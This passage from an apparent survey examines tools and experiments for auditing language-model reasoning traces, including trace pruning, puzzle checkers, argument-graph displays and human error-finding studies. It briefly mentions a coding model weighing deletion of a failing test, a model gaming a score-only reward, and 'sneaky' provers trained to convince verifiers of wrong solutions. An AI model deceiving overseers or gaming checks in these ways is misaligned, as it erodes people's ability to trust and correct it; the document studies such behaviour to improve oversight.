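Lee and colleagues suggested in their 2025 preview that long traces could be compressed by keeping only the answer's ancestors, the steps from which a path leads to the answer. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) turned logic-puzzle traces from three open models into graphs of claims. In a sample of traces that solved the puzzle, the graphs averaged 168 claims, about 43% of which supported the solution. Keeping only those would leave roughly 70 claims, which is a big improvement but still a long list to check.

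Pruning also removes the failed attempts, which are evidence about whether the answer is right. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw a graph of each trace, marking the abandoned steps. Among traces for the same question, those with a larger share of abandoned steps were less likely to end in the right answer. This held for all ten models in both mathematics and science, and the share of abandoned steps predicted correctness more consistently than the length of the trace or the amount of reviewing in it.

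They also tested whether failed branches do harm. Removing them from traces that had gone wrong raised accuracy substantially, which suggests that a failed attempt can affect what the model writes after dropping it. ReasoningFlow counts such an attempt as unused because no later step cites it as a premise, but that label describes only the written argument.

Pruning can even remove a correct solution. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied traces from a small model, Qwen3-8B, on three kinds of puzzle. One was the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In a typical failure, the trace already contained a correct solution, but the model committed to another answer that rested on an invalid step. Someone who saw only the steps that answer depended on might find the invalid one but would not know that the model had solved the puzzle.

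An overseer looking for bad intentions rather than mistakes has even more reason to keep the abandoned plans. If a coding model considers deleting a test that its program fails, and then decides to fix the program, the pruned trace would contain only the fix.

The display could fold these steps away instead of deleting them. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a design of this kind for ReasoningFlow's labels. It proposes summaries that link to the original passages and show how many steps they hide and which disagreements remain unresolved. One line would be enough to summarize the beam trace: "The model first read the load as 120 kg and answered 'safe'."

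### Puzzle traces, where a program can check the claims

ReasoningFlow has to rely on a language model to judge whether a step is correct. Puzzles have fixed rules and known solutions, so a program can do part of this checking.

Berdoz and colleagues draw their detailed results from Tents, a puzzle about placing tents beside trees on a grid. GPT-5.2 and a set of fixed patterns extract claims from the trace, such as "this cell contains a tent", and discard any that the text doesn't support. For each remaining claim, GPT-5-mini then searches a list of rules written for Tents to find a single rule that derives the claim from earlier ones. If the rule needs a premise that the trace never states, the system inserts a placeholder to mark the gap, which ReasoningFlow doesn't do.

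A program then compares the claims with the clues and the solution. It skips claims that depend on the state of a half-finished grid, which make up less than 15% of the total. In 35 traces that solved the puzzle, 90% of the claims were true, compared with 78% in 10 traces that failed.

The program checks the claims but not the links between them. The researchers inspected 200 links by hand, counting all the premises of one inference as a single link. Even in a small world with a fixed list of rules, only 151 (75.5%) were completely right. Most of the others lacked a premise, an omission that readers find harder to notice than a false statement.

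Repeated runs on the same trace also produced somewhat different sets of claims. On average, two runs had 79% to 98% of their combined claims in common, depending on which model had written the trace.

Li, Wang and colleagues built a system that checks whether a reasoning model had grounds for a claim, which is different from checking whether the claim is true. A lucky guess about a cell in a puzzle, for example, is true, but nothing in the trace supports it. A language model converts each step of the trace into one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, adopting a hypothesis or rejecting one. An ordinary program then replays the operations and records what the trace has established so far. It can check whether a new result follows from that record and the rules of the puzzle, and whether a hypothesis that the reasoning model drops could still have led to a solution.

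Four expert annotators confirmed 78% of the steps this system flagged as unsupported, but only 9% of those flagged by a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps. The system found 80% of all the unsupported steps the annotators confirmed, though this excludes any that every method missed. Among traces of the same length on the same task, those with at least one invalid derivation had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer.

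Abandoned branches were harder to judge. The annotators confirmed only 32% of the system's reports that the model had given up on an approach too early, even though they could see the system's record. The text alone rarely shows whether an abandoned approach could still have worked. Words like "alternatively" are also a poor guide, since half of the steps flagged as premature on the basis of such words had left a branch that could not have worked.

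These methods need a list of claims, rules or operations for each kind of problem. Berdoz and colleagues expect their method to extend to mathematics, where software can check equations, and to programming, where tests can check part of the code. It would not extend to the beam example, because a program could check that 1,200 × 9.81 is 11,772 but could not tell from the trace whether there was a second beam.

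### A Toulmin score for whole traces

*TRACE*, the metric based on Toulmin's layout, needs no such list and no links. It reduces a trace to a single number. A small classifier tags each sentence with any of eight labels. Six come from Toulmin: claim, evidence, warrant, backing (support for the warrant), qualifier and rebuttal. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's account of how people supervise their own thinking. The score is then:

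score = 0.7 × *V* + 0.3 × *C*

*V* measures how closely each sentence's labels match an approved combination, averaged over the trace. A plain claim gets 1, a claim with a qualifier gets 0.5, and a sentence that only monitors gets 0. *C* depends on how the labels change from one sentence to the next:

*C* = ½ × ((good moves − bad moves) ÷ all moves + 1)

Going from a warrant to a claim is a good move, and going from one qualifier to another is a bad one.

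The reported correlation of 0.74 with accuracy is based on 273 data points, each of which is one model's average score and accuracy on one benchmark. Models may hedge more on hard benchmarks and also get more answers wrong, which could produce much of the correlation even if the score is uninformative about any particular argument. The figure is also probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many sets of good and bad moves and kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy.

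The signal is much weaker for single traces. Correct answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher than incorrect ones on average, depending on the subject, while benchmark averages ranged from about 0.41 to 0.77. When used to predict which of two answers GPT-4.1 would prefer, the score was right 64% of the time in mathematics, 56% in coding and 50% in creative writing, which is no better than chance.

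The correlation is almost no evidence of whether a person could audit the trace. An auditor needs to find the faulty step, and *TRACE* doesn't record which evidence belongs to which claim. In the beam trace, the wrong calculation in steps 2 to 4 has much the same form as the right one in steps 6 to 9, so the two would probably get similar scores. Step 5, where the model goes back to the question, would get 0 for *V*, though the move from there to step 6 would count as good. The classifier is also weakest on warrants, with an F1 of 0.547, and hidden assumptions are most likely to be in the warrants.

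In a training experiment, a high score did not guarantee a good argument. When the researchers rewarded a small model for its score alone, it wrote a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. When they also rewarded length, it wrote well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced both problems, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems reached 84.7%, compared with 77.9% for training without the score. The score may therefore be useful in training, provided something else keeps the content accurate and relevant.

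It could still make auditing harder. The score penalizes hedging, but in the traces that Lee and colleagues studied, expressions of doubt helped identify wrong steps. In the previous section's experiment on moral verdicts, readers reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident. A model that learned to score well by hedging less would remove a useful warning and might make its readers less watchful.

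## Interfaces that show which step rests on which

To use the links between steps, an auditor needs a display that makes them easy to follow. ReasonDiag, which Chen and colleagues presented in March 2026, draws the links and marks the steps it classifies as wrong. A reader can start from a doubtful answer and trace it back to the sentence where the reasoning failed.

### From a trace to a diagram

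ReasonDiag first splits the trace into sentences. GPT-5 gives each sentence one or more roles, such as planning, recalling a fact, computing, expressing doubt or stating the final answer. It also identifies the sentences that make a checkable claim, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and filters out those that don't, such as "Let us consider this approach". This saves effort, but it could miss an assumption phrased as a plan. If the beam trace had contained "let's treat this as a single beam", the system might have skipped it.

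GPT-5 then links each checkable sentence to its premises, using a method called PARC. To check facts, a tool called Loki breaks the sentence into small queries, searches the web and sorts the results into supporting, opposing and irrelevant. If the sources conflict or the search finds nothing, ReasonDiag flags a factual error. It could therefore flag a true statement about a particular beam because no web page mentions that beam. To check the logic, GPT-5 translates the sentence and its premises into formulas for Z3, a widely used solver.

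The paper's example shows why a reader needs the links between steps as well as the flags. A model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It writes that the launch was in 1992, when it was in 1990, and then computes 2025 − 1992. The subtraction is correct, but the result is wrong because it depends on the wrong launch year.

The top of the screen shows the steps as circles along a line. Red arcs run forward from each error to the steps that depend on it, and grey arcs run back from each expression of doubt to the step being doubted. A second view groups the steps into sections with short summaries and draws lines from premises to conclusions. A red outline marks a step that seems right in itself but depends on a wrong one. Clicking a factual error shows the web evidence, and clicking a logical error shows the premises. The original text stays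 visible alongside.

### How PARC finds the premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step in a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC) as the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. To find the premises, they give a language model the question, all the earlier steps and the step to analyze, and ask which earlier steps that step relies on directly. They also tried asking about one pair of steps at a time, but that took far more calls, and the models often mistook indirect dependencies for direct ones.

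Chen and colleagues chose PARC because of its reported recall of 90%. On four sets of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of the premises and GPT-4o found 90% to 94%, though the small model Qwen 2.5 7B found only 60% to 73%. The solutions to these problems averaged 7.3 steps, whereas the traces in ReasonDiag's test averaged 156 sentences. The reference premises came from a model, o1-preview, and two of the researchers disagreed with it on four of the 71 samples they checked. On long traces with human labels, the best model in the previous section had an F1 of only 0.646 for links, though that scheme has many more kinds of link.

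Mukherjee and colleagues care more about recall than precision because an extra premise doesn't stop anyone from verifying a step, while a missing one might. In ReasonDiag, however, extra links can do harm because the system passes error marks along them, so a false link can put a red outline on a step unrelated to the error. Between 14% and 31% of the links that Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o proposed were not in the reference.

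PARC also gives the model only a step's premises when it judges that step's logic, which keeps out irrelevant text that could affect its judgment. A program then finds steps, like the Hubble subtraction, that are sound in themselves but rest on a wrong premise. These are called accumulation errors. In incorrect solutions to school problems, GPT-4o recognized 13% of them when it read everything and 45% with PARC.

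The narrower view also produced more false alarms. In solutions that reached the right answer to harder problems, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 96% of steps correctly with the full text and 78% with PARC. Models were also better at finding errors that GPT-4o planted than errors that arose naturally, so a test with planted errors may make a checker look better than it is.

### What the solver tests

GAAR's solver tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises by searching for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A solver can also test whether a conclusion is merely consistent with its premises, by searching for a case where the premises and the conclusion are all true.

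Chen and colleagues say they want to know whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but the procedure they describe tests whether it is consistent with them. The program takes the premises as constraints, adds the conclusion and checks whether Z3 can satisfy them all. Two premises from the beam argument, that the load weighs 11,772 N and that the beam's rating is 10,000 N, can illustrate the difference.

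| Proposed conclusion | Consistent with the premises? | Follows from the premises? |
|---|---|---|
| The load is unsafe. | Yes | No |
| The load is safe. | Yes | No |
| The load weighs 1,177 N. | No | No |
| The load weighs more than 10,000 N. | Yes | Yes |

A consistency test accepts both "safe" and "unsafe", because nothing in the formulas connects weight and rating to safety. It would catch the contradiction in the third row but miss any gap in the reasoning.

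The paper also claims that any small leap or unstated assumption makes the formulas unsatisfiable. This is false for both tests, because the premises of a step with a leap are consistent with both the conclusion and its negation, so the formulas remain satisfiable. The published prompts produce the formulas but don't include the call to the solver, so we can't tell from them which test ReasonDiag runs.

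If the system does test whether conclusions follow, it can raise false alarms instead. It would flag "the load is unsafe" because the trace never states that one beam carries the whole load, or that exceeding a rating is unsafe. If there is only one beam, the reasoning is sound. The flag would still be useful if it showed that a premise was missing, but ReasonDiag reports a "logical error" and lists the premises it has.

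*VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system that also uses Z3 and distinguishes these cases. It first checks whether a step contradicts what the trace has already established, and if so, labels it "contradiction". Otherwise, it checks whether the step follows. If the step doesn't follow, the system looks for additional premises in the context, and labels the step "ungrounded" if it finds no adequate ones. People who tried ReasonDiag asked for a similar distinction between missing and contradicting evidence.

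### The reviewer's workload

To test ReasonDiag's error detection, Chen and colleagues took 13 traces from DeltaBench, a collection of long traces with labelled errors. Of the 2,030 sentences in these traces, 1,171 were checkable. Annotators from a pool of ten marked the errors, including those that the model later corrected. The researchers compared ReasonDiag with two prompts that simply ask GPT-5 to find wrong sentences. The first was a plain yes-or-no prompt from earlier research, and the second was DeltaBench's own prompt, which they adapted to judge sentences instead of sections.

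ReasonDiag had a precision of 0.306 and a recall of 0.801. The plain prompt had a precision of 0.432 and a recall of 0.658, and also a higher F1 (0.470 against 0.386). DeltaBench's prompt scored about 0.05 or less on everything. For a trace with 20 real errors, these rates would give a reviewer roughly the following:

| Method | Real errors found | Flags to check | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
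| ReasonDiag | 16 | 52 | 36 |
| Plain prompt | 13 | 30 | 17 |
| DeltaBench's prompt | 1 | 16 | 15 |

ReasonDiag finds about three more errors than the plain prompt but raises 22 more flags. The advantage in errors found is uncertain, because ReasonDiag's recall was higher on seven of the 13 traces, equal on three and lower on three, and a paired t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.10.

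Chen and colleagues argue that recall matters more than precision. A missed error either misleads the reader or makes them search the whole trace, whereas a false alarm only adds a check within a much smaller set of sentences. They also cite earlier research suggesting that users of AI systems prefer high recall.

This argument depends on the flagged set being much smaller than the trace. The traces had 90 checkable sentences on average, so 52 flags would cover more than half of a typical trace. The reported rates also give every trace equal weight, which hides ReasonDiag's low precision on long ones. On the five traces with more than 100 checkable sentences, its precision averaged 0.11, compared with 0.32 for the plain prompt.

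The worst case had 154 checkable sentences. The published rates imply that it contained seven errors and that ReasonDiag found all of them by flagging at least 128 sentences. The plain prompt found five of the seven with nine flags. A reviewer with 128 flags might as well read the whole trace. On a trace with 59 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found 92% of the errors and 79% of its flags were right, but a reviewer can't know in advance whether the flags on a given trace will be that accurate.

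According to the paper, 44% of false alarms spread from an earlier step that the system had wrongly flagged. One trace contained the correct claim that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is the difference of two triangular numbers (numbers such as 1, 1 + 2 and 1 + 2 + 3). For example, 4 + 5 + 6 is 21 − 6. The system found a similar but different claim through web search and treated it as a refutation, and 18 consecutive steps turned red. A reviewer who recognizes such a mistake can dismiss all the flags that spread from it at once. In the example with 20 errors, this could remove about 16 of the 36 false alarms, leaving 36 flags in total to check, which is still more than the plain prompt gives.

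Despite the high recall, four of the 20 errors have no flag, so reviewers who need to find every error still have to read the unflagged sentences. Reviewers may also learn to dismiss flags too quickly because there are two false alarms for every real error. The technical test couldn't measure whether this happens.

Errors that affect the answer deserve more attention than those that don't. In the previous section's study, about four in five errors did not affect the answer. If the same proportion held here, only about three of the 16 errors found would matter to the answer. ReasonDiag can filter steps by how much they contribute to the final answer, which may save more work than improving precision by a few points. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* proposes a related method, ranking each step by its uncertainty multiplied by the weight of the conclusions that depend on it. Nobody has tested that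 formula yet, and any mistakes in the links would carry over into the ranking.

### Sixteen people and two traces

Chen and colleagues then interviewed 16 people from a local university, aged 18 to 31, who used ReasonDiag on two traces. In sessions of about 50 minutes, participants judged whether the reasoning was correct, located the errors and explained their causes.

The first trace was a calculation of 97 steps. A mathematics undergraduate filtered the display to show the final answer, saw its red outline and followed the links back to a subtraction. It called for borrowing one from the thousands but left the thousands digit unchanged.

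In the second trace, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about how many at-bats the Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. A doctoral student in machine learning followed the answer back to statistics that the model had qualified with phrases such as "I recall" and "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated them without the hedges, although the model had found no new evidence. The student also noticed that the model had collected facts about another player, Roy White, and then moved on without comparing the two players.

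The links are useful here because they show that the confident statement rests only on a guess. In plain text, a reader who reached the confident version might not remember the hesitant one. A system that reconstructs arguments should also preserve the hesitation, because rewriting "I recall this, but I'm not sure" as an unhedged premise would remove the evidence that exposed the problem.

On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated ReasonDiag 6.25 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging correctness. The lowest rating was 5.44, for how clearly the overview showed errors spreading. Many complained about the density of the lines, and one said that with many crossings it became impossible to tell which steps were connected. Another said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". People could quickly diagnose factual errors from the web evidence, but they had to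 work through the argument themselves to diagnose subtle logical errors.

The paper concludes that ReasonDiag helps people "compared to reading plain texts alone", but nobody in the interviews did the tasks with plain text. It also doesn't report how many of the 16 participants found the errors. The interviews show that people liked the tool and that at least two of them used it to trace a mistake, but not that people audit better with it.

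### ReTrace shows phases instead of premises

In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared two displays of reasoning traces with plain text. Their system, ReTrace, divides a DeepSeek-R1 trace into phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups consecutive steps into these phases and summarizes each phase. One display shows the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline, and readers can click through to the original words in both.

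ReTrace doesn't show which step supports which. The researchers tried a diagram of nodes and links in a pilot with four experts, one of whom liked the arrows. They dropped it because in dense traces it offered no advantage over reading from left to right or top to bottom. That fits the complaints about ReasonDiag's crossing lines, but a timeline doesn't show the dependencies between steps that those lines are meant to show.

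Eighteen people each studied three traces, one in each format. The table gives medians or the number of people who were right.

| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of steps spent on checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
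| Judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Ease of the task (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Perceived logical soundness (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The displays made the work feel easier, although people were not significantly faster. The gains in comprehension are harder to interpret because ReTrace prints the share of steps in each phase, so participants could read off the estimate. It also provides summaries, which would help anyone asked to write one.

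Judgements of the answer did not improve, but there was little room to improve because 17 of 18 people were already right with plain text. One problem asked how many clips Natalia sold in total after selling 48 in April and half as many in May. Participants could work that out without reading the trace, so the study provides little evidence about traces whose answers are hard to check.

In the last row, the median rating for soundness is a point higher with the blocks, even though the reasoning was the same in every format. Felder and colleagues present this as a slightly better result, and with 18 people the difference may be chance. But it should worry an auditor, because a display that makes the same reasoning look sounder could also make a bad argument more convincing.

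### GroundWork lets people edit the argument

*GroundWork* shows support relations in more detail than either of the other systems, but it works on collections of documents instead of traces. A language model extracts claims, grounds, warrants, backing, qualifiers and rebuttals, and links them to their source passages. A rebuttal can target a claim, its grounds or the warrant between them, so the graph could represent the objection that there are two beams. The model can suggest changes, but they take effect only when a person accepts them.

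In one of the paper's three scenarios, a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing therapy. GroundWork finds 16 pieces of evidence for the claim and four against it. Twelve of the 16 come from studies in mice, while a clinical trial found that fewer patients responded with the drug (27.7%) than without it (36.0%). The claim about patients needs the warrant that results in mice carry over to people. No source states this, so GroundWork marks the warrant as inferred. The researcher then narrows the claim to mice.

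The beam argument needs this kind of display, which shows the missing premise, marks it as an addition and lets users challenge it. Users can also set evidence aside to see what depends on it. In a legal scenario, leaving out one investigator's report removed half of the support for a claim.

The scenarios, though, are the researchers' own demonstrations and don't measure what users achieved. The other evidence comes from guided sessions of about an hour with four professionals, in consulting, product development, law and immunology. They recognized the parts of the graph from their own work and valued being able to question one part at a time. The study didn't measure whether they found more flaws or reached better conclusions than they would have with documents alone.

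The four also described what such a graph omits. The lawyer explained that a supreme court ruling outweighs lower ones, so counting the items for and against a claim can mislead. The consultant said that organizing the documents was also a way to understand them, and worried about losing control by handing that work over. An auditor who receives a finished reconstruction may face the same loss. The paper warns that a coherent structure is not evidence of sound reasoning.

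GroundWork would need changes before it could handle traces. It has little support for claims that hold only under some condition, but reasoning models often make an assumption, derive its consequences and then drop it.

*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* describes a planned study that would test some of what these evaluations left out. It would compare ordinary chat, chat with the raw reasoning, and a workspace with linked graphs, using conversations that contain both correct and incorrect advice. It would count how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. The researchers also plan to check the graph's links against human annotations before attributing any effect to the display.

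## Experiments on how the form of reasoning affects error-finding

Two controlled experiments have counted the errors people find when reasoning comes in different forms. Readers did better with a graph than with plain text in one experiment, but better with plain step-by-step text than with more structured formats in the other. Both experiments used solutions of only a few steps, far shorter than the traces ReasonDiag displays, but they measured how often readers were right, which ReasonDiag's interviews did not.

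### The same solution, displayed four ways

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school arithmetic problems, such as finding the area in square feet of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps and named the faulty step in any they thought was wrong. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, one for each of nine error types, including wrong calculations, wrong unit conversions, invented facts and missing steps.

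Each student saw only one of four formats:

- **Plain text** gave the solution as a series of paragraphs.
- **Interactive text** put the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour, and showed one step at a time.
- **Pseudo-code** wrote each step as a line of a simple program.
- **The graph** made each quantity a node and each operation an arrow. For the bathroom, "10 tiles" and "6 inches" would lead to "60 inches", and that to "5 feet".

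The pseudo-code and graph formats also had the side panel, the summary and the colours. A language model first tagged the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, and every format was rendered from the same tagged version to keep the content the same.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
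| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People with the graph judged solutions correctly 12.1 percentage points more often than people with plain text. But interactive text, which has no graph, accounted for 7.1 of those points, and the graph itself added only 5.0. For finding the faulty step, interactive text accounted for 13.2 points of the 19.1-point gain.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the side panel, the summary, the colours and the step buttons. The summary could account for much of the 7.1 points, because it lets a reader catch a miscopied number by comparing two short lists. An auditor could get that benefit without any reconstruction of the argument.

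Zhou and colleagues report that people did significantly better with all three interactive formats than with plain text, both at judging solutions and at finding the faulty step. The three formats did not differ significantly from one another. With about 30 people per format and ten solutions each, chance could easily shift the gap between two formats by 6 points. The graph's extra 5.0 points might therefore reflect no benefit, or a benefit twice that size.

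Some of the published statistics can't be right. The same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) appears for accuracy, localization and time, although no two formats differed significantly in time. One localization result has a U of 300.8, but U counts pairs of people, with ties as halves, so it has to be a whole number or end in .5.

The p-value for interactive text against plain text is also doubtful. Zhou and colleagues give 0.047 for judging solutions, after correcting for multiple comparisons. But their U statistic and effect size imply about 0.03 before a correction for three comparisons and about 0.08 after it. On the same recalculation, the graph is still significantly better than plain text. We can therefore be fairly confident that the graph, panel, summary and colours together helped, but not about how much each contributed.

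### Suspicion, and the missing steps

Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called all of them wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any format. Some of the improvement could therefore come from greater suspicion rather than better checking. Localization is stronger evidence because a suspicious student still has to find the step with the error. With plain text, students often detected an error but could not locate it, while with the graph their detection and localization scores were almost the same.

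Each student judged only one correct solution, so the experiment has only about 30 judgements per format to estimate false alarms from. That is too few to tell whether the graph makes people reject sound reasoning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire people. The gap is serious because an auditor whose traces are mostly sound would spend much of the time on false alarms.

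The result for missing steps is also inconclusive. Detection did not differ significantly between formats for missing steps or any other single kind of error. Each student saw only one missing step, so even detection rates of 60% and 80% in two formats would not have differed significantly. Zhou and colleagues interpret the pattern across error types as a sign that the benefits are general. The same pattern could occur if a graph helps people catch bad arithmetic but not omissions. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers of moral reasoning found omissions the hardest errors to notice.

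A graph of stated quantities has no node for an unwritten step. A reader might still notice a number with no arrow leading to it, which is harder to see in a paragraph. But the unstated premise that one beam carries the whole load isn't a number, so the graph wouldn't show that it is missing.

The students could also have solved these problems themselves. As Zhou and colleagues argue, checking a solution is a different task from producing one, just as reviewing code differs from writing it. But a reader who can work out that the bathroom has an area of 50 square feet already knows whether to look for an error. People auditing an advanced model often won't be able to work out the answer themselves.

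### Six prompts, six different texts

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, varied the writing instead of the display. They had GPT-5 solve each problem under six prompting methods:

- **Direct answer**: answer without being asked for any reasoning.
- **Plain step-by-step**: the familiar instruction "Let's think step by step".
- **Self-consistency**: sample several chains of reasoning and take the majority answer.
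- **Plan-and-Solve**: write a plan, then carry it out.
- **Least-to-Most**: split the problem into smaller questions and answer them in order.
- **Buffer of Thoughts**: retrieve a general template for this type of problem and fill it in.

The problems were school arithmetic, factual questions that combine several sources, and logic and language puzzles. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 problems, out of 140 candidates, that GPT-5 solved correctly with all six methods. The resulting texts averaged 3.8 steps.

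Fifty people completed the study. For the error-finding task, each person judged one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error. The errors were wrong calculations or false premises.

Readers flagged between 92% and 96% of the flawed texts in each format, so the format hardly affected whether they noticed an error, but it did affect whether they found the faulty step. The second column of the table follows Lim and colleagues in leaving out people who missed the error or couldn't name a step. The third column counts everyone who saw a flawed text.

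| Format | Right step, among readers who named one | Right step, among all readers of flawed texts | False alarms on correct texts | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 21 of 24 (88%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Least-to-Most | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 19 of 26 (73%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Self-consistency | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 30 of 46 (65%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
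| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 15 of 26 (58%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

Self-consistency has more judgements because people rated several chains for each problem. The remaining five people saw no difference between the formats.

Lim and colleagues report no significance tests. A Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.004 for the difference in localization between plain step-by-step text and Plan-and-Solve. This is only a rough guide, since the test assumes independent judgements and the same people judged both formats. Plain text had two false alarms and Plan-and-Solve had five, a difference with a p-value of about 0.4. Lim and colleagues point out that Least-to-Most had about 2.7 times the false-alarm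 rate of plain text, but this ratio is also based on only five false alarms against two.

Even the difference in localization rests on so few texts that one badly placed error could change the result considerably. Plain step-by-step text and Plan-and-Solve each had six flawed examples, three in arithmetic and three in puzzles, so an average of four people read each one.

How readers classified the errors gives some sign of this. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a Plan-and-Solve text identified the kind of error correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text. The errors planted in the Plan-and-Solve texts may simply have been less clear. The mix of problems also differed, because only Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts had errors in the factual questions.

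Reading the same problem six times probably made errors easier to notice, because by the third or fourth version a reader could see that the answers disagreed. The random order should have spread this advantage evenly across the formats, but the high detection rates wouldn't apply to someone who has only one trace to check and no other versions to compare it with.

### Is simpler text easier to check?

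Lim and colleagues conclude that simpler traces support error-finding better than structured ones. Their counts only partly support this. Least-to-Most is highly structured, but readers who named a step were right almost as often with it as with plain text. With the direct answer, which has the least structure, readers who named a step were right only 60% of the time, although locating an error means less in a format that shows little reasoning.

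Repetition might explain the pattern better. The two formats with the lowest localization were Plan-and-Solve, which gives a plan and then its execution, and Buffer of Thoughts, which gives a template and then the filled-in version. If a wrong figure appears in both parts, a reader can easily pick the second appearance and be marked wrong. This explanation is untested but worth testing, because a display that puts a reconstruction beside the original trace also shows every error twice.

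The mismatch between the formats people liked and the formats that helped them is also smaller than it first appears. Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but only by 13 votes to 11. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, more people chose plain step-by-step text (16 of 50) than any other. For locating errors, 13 chose Least-to-Most and 10 chose plain text, the two formats in which people did best.

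A separate task asked readers which step mattered most for the answer and which one introduced an important supporting fact. They rarely agreed, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.11 to 0.37 for the most important step and from 0.05 to 0.48 for the supporting step. Least-to-Most had the lowest agreement on supporting steps, even though it divides the problem into explicit parts. Readers could see the parts but still disagreed about which ones supported which. An argument graph is meant to show these support relations, which none of the six formats did.

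### Why both results can be true

Zhou and colleagues kept the solution the same and changed how it looked. Lim and colleagues changed the prompt, which they acknowledge also changed the solution's wording, length and steps. Their participants didn't see a graph or an interactive display. So a better display may help people check a given solution even if asking the model to plan before it writes does not.

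The two experiments' plain-text scores for finding the faulty step, 66.1% and 95.5%, aren't comparable. The higher figure leaves out readers who missed the error, covers two kinds of planted error instead of nine, and comes from people who also saw five other versions of the problem.

Reconstructing an argument changes both its display and its text. Drawing arrows between steps resembles what Zhou and colleagues did, but deleting steps, rewording them and adding implicit premises produces a new text. How well readers find errors then also depends on how well that text is written. They could do worse with a clear graph of a poor reconstruction than with the original paragraphs.

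Neither experiment tested an argument graph reconstructed from a long trace. In Zhou and colleagues' graph, the nodes are quantities and the arrows are arithmetic operations, so it cannot represent an undercut or an implicit premise. The solutions were also short and orderly, with no abandoned attempts to separate from the final argument. Readers of a graph extracted from a trace of several hundred steps would have to deal with missing links and crossing lines, which the students did not.

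A direct test would give two groups the same long traces, one group as plain text and the other as an automatically extracted graph, with any extraction mistakes left in. It would need enough sound traces to measure false alarms. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* argues for measuring readability, preference, correctness and calibrated trust separately. Calibrated trust matters because a display can change how readily people accept an answer without changing how many errors they find.

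### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers could train a model to write text that is easy to check, instead of reorganizing its text afterwards. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old, but the experiment is still useful because it included a large test with people.

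A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school arithmetic problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and with incorrect solutions when its role is "sneaky". In alternating rounds, the verifier learns from the prover's earlier solutions, and then the prover learns to convince the new verifier.

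The aim is to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness**: the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness**: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a sneaky prover of the same kind can write.

A verifier that accepted everything would easily meet the first condition, but its approval would mean nothing. The game includes the sneaky prover to prevent this. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, for an idealized prover that can write any solution, a stable outcome of the game exists exactly when both conditions hold. Real models only approximate this ideal.

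The reward that worked best depends on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch of attempts:

- *V*′, if the solution scores above average and fits the prover's role;
- −*V*′, if it scores above average but doesn't fit the role;
- −1, if it scores average or below.

A helpful prover therefore receives the highest reward for a correct solution that is unusually convincing, and the lowest for an incorrect one that is equally convincing.

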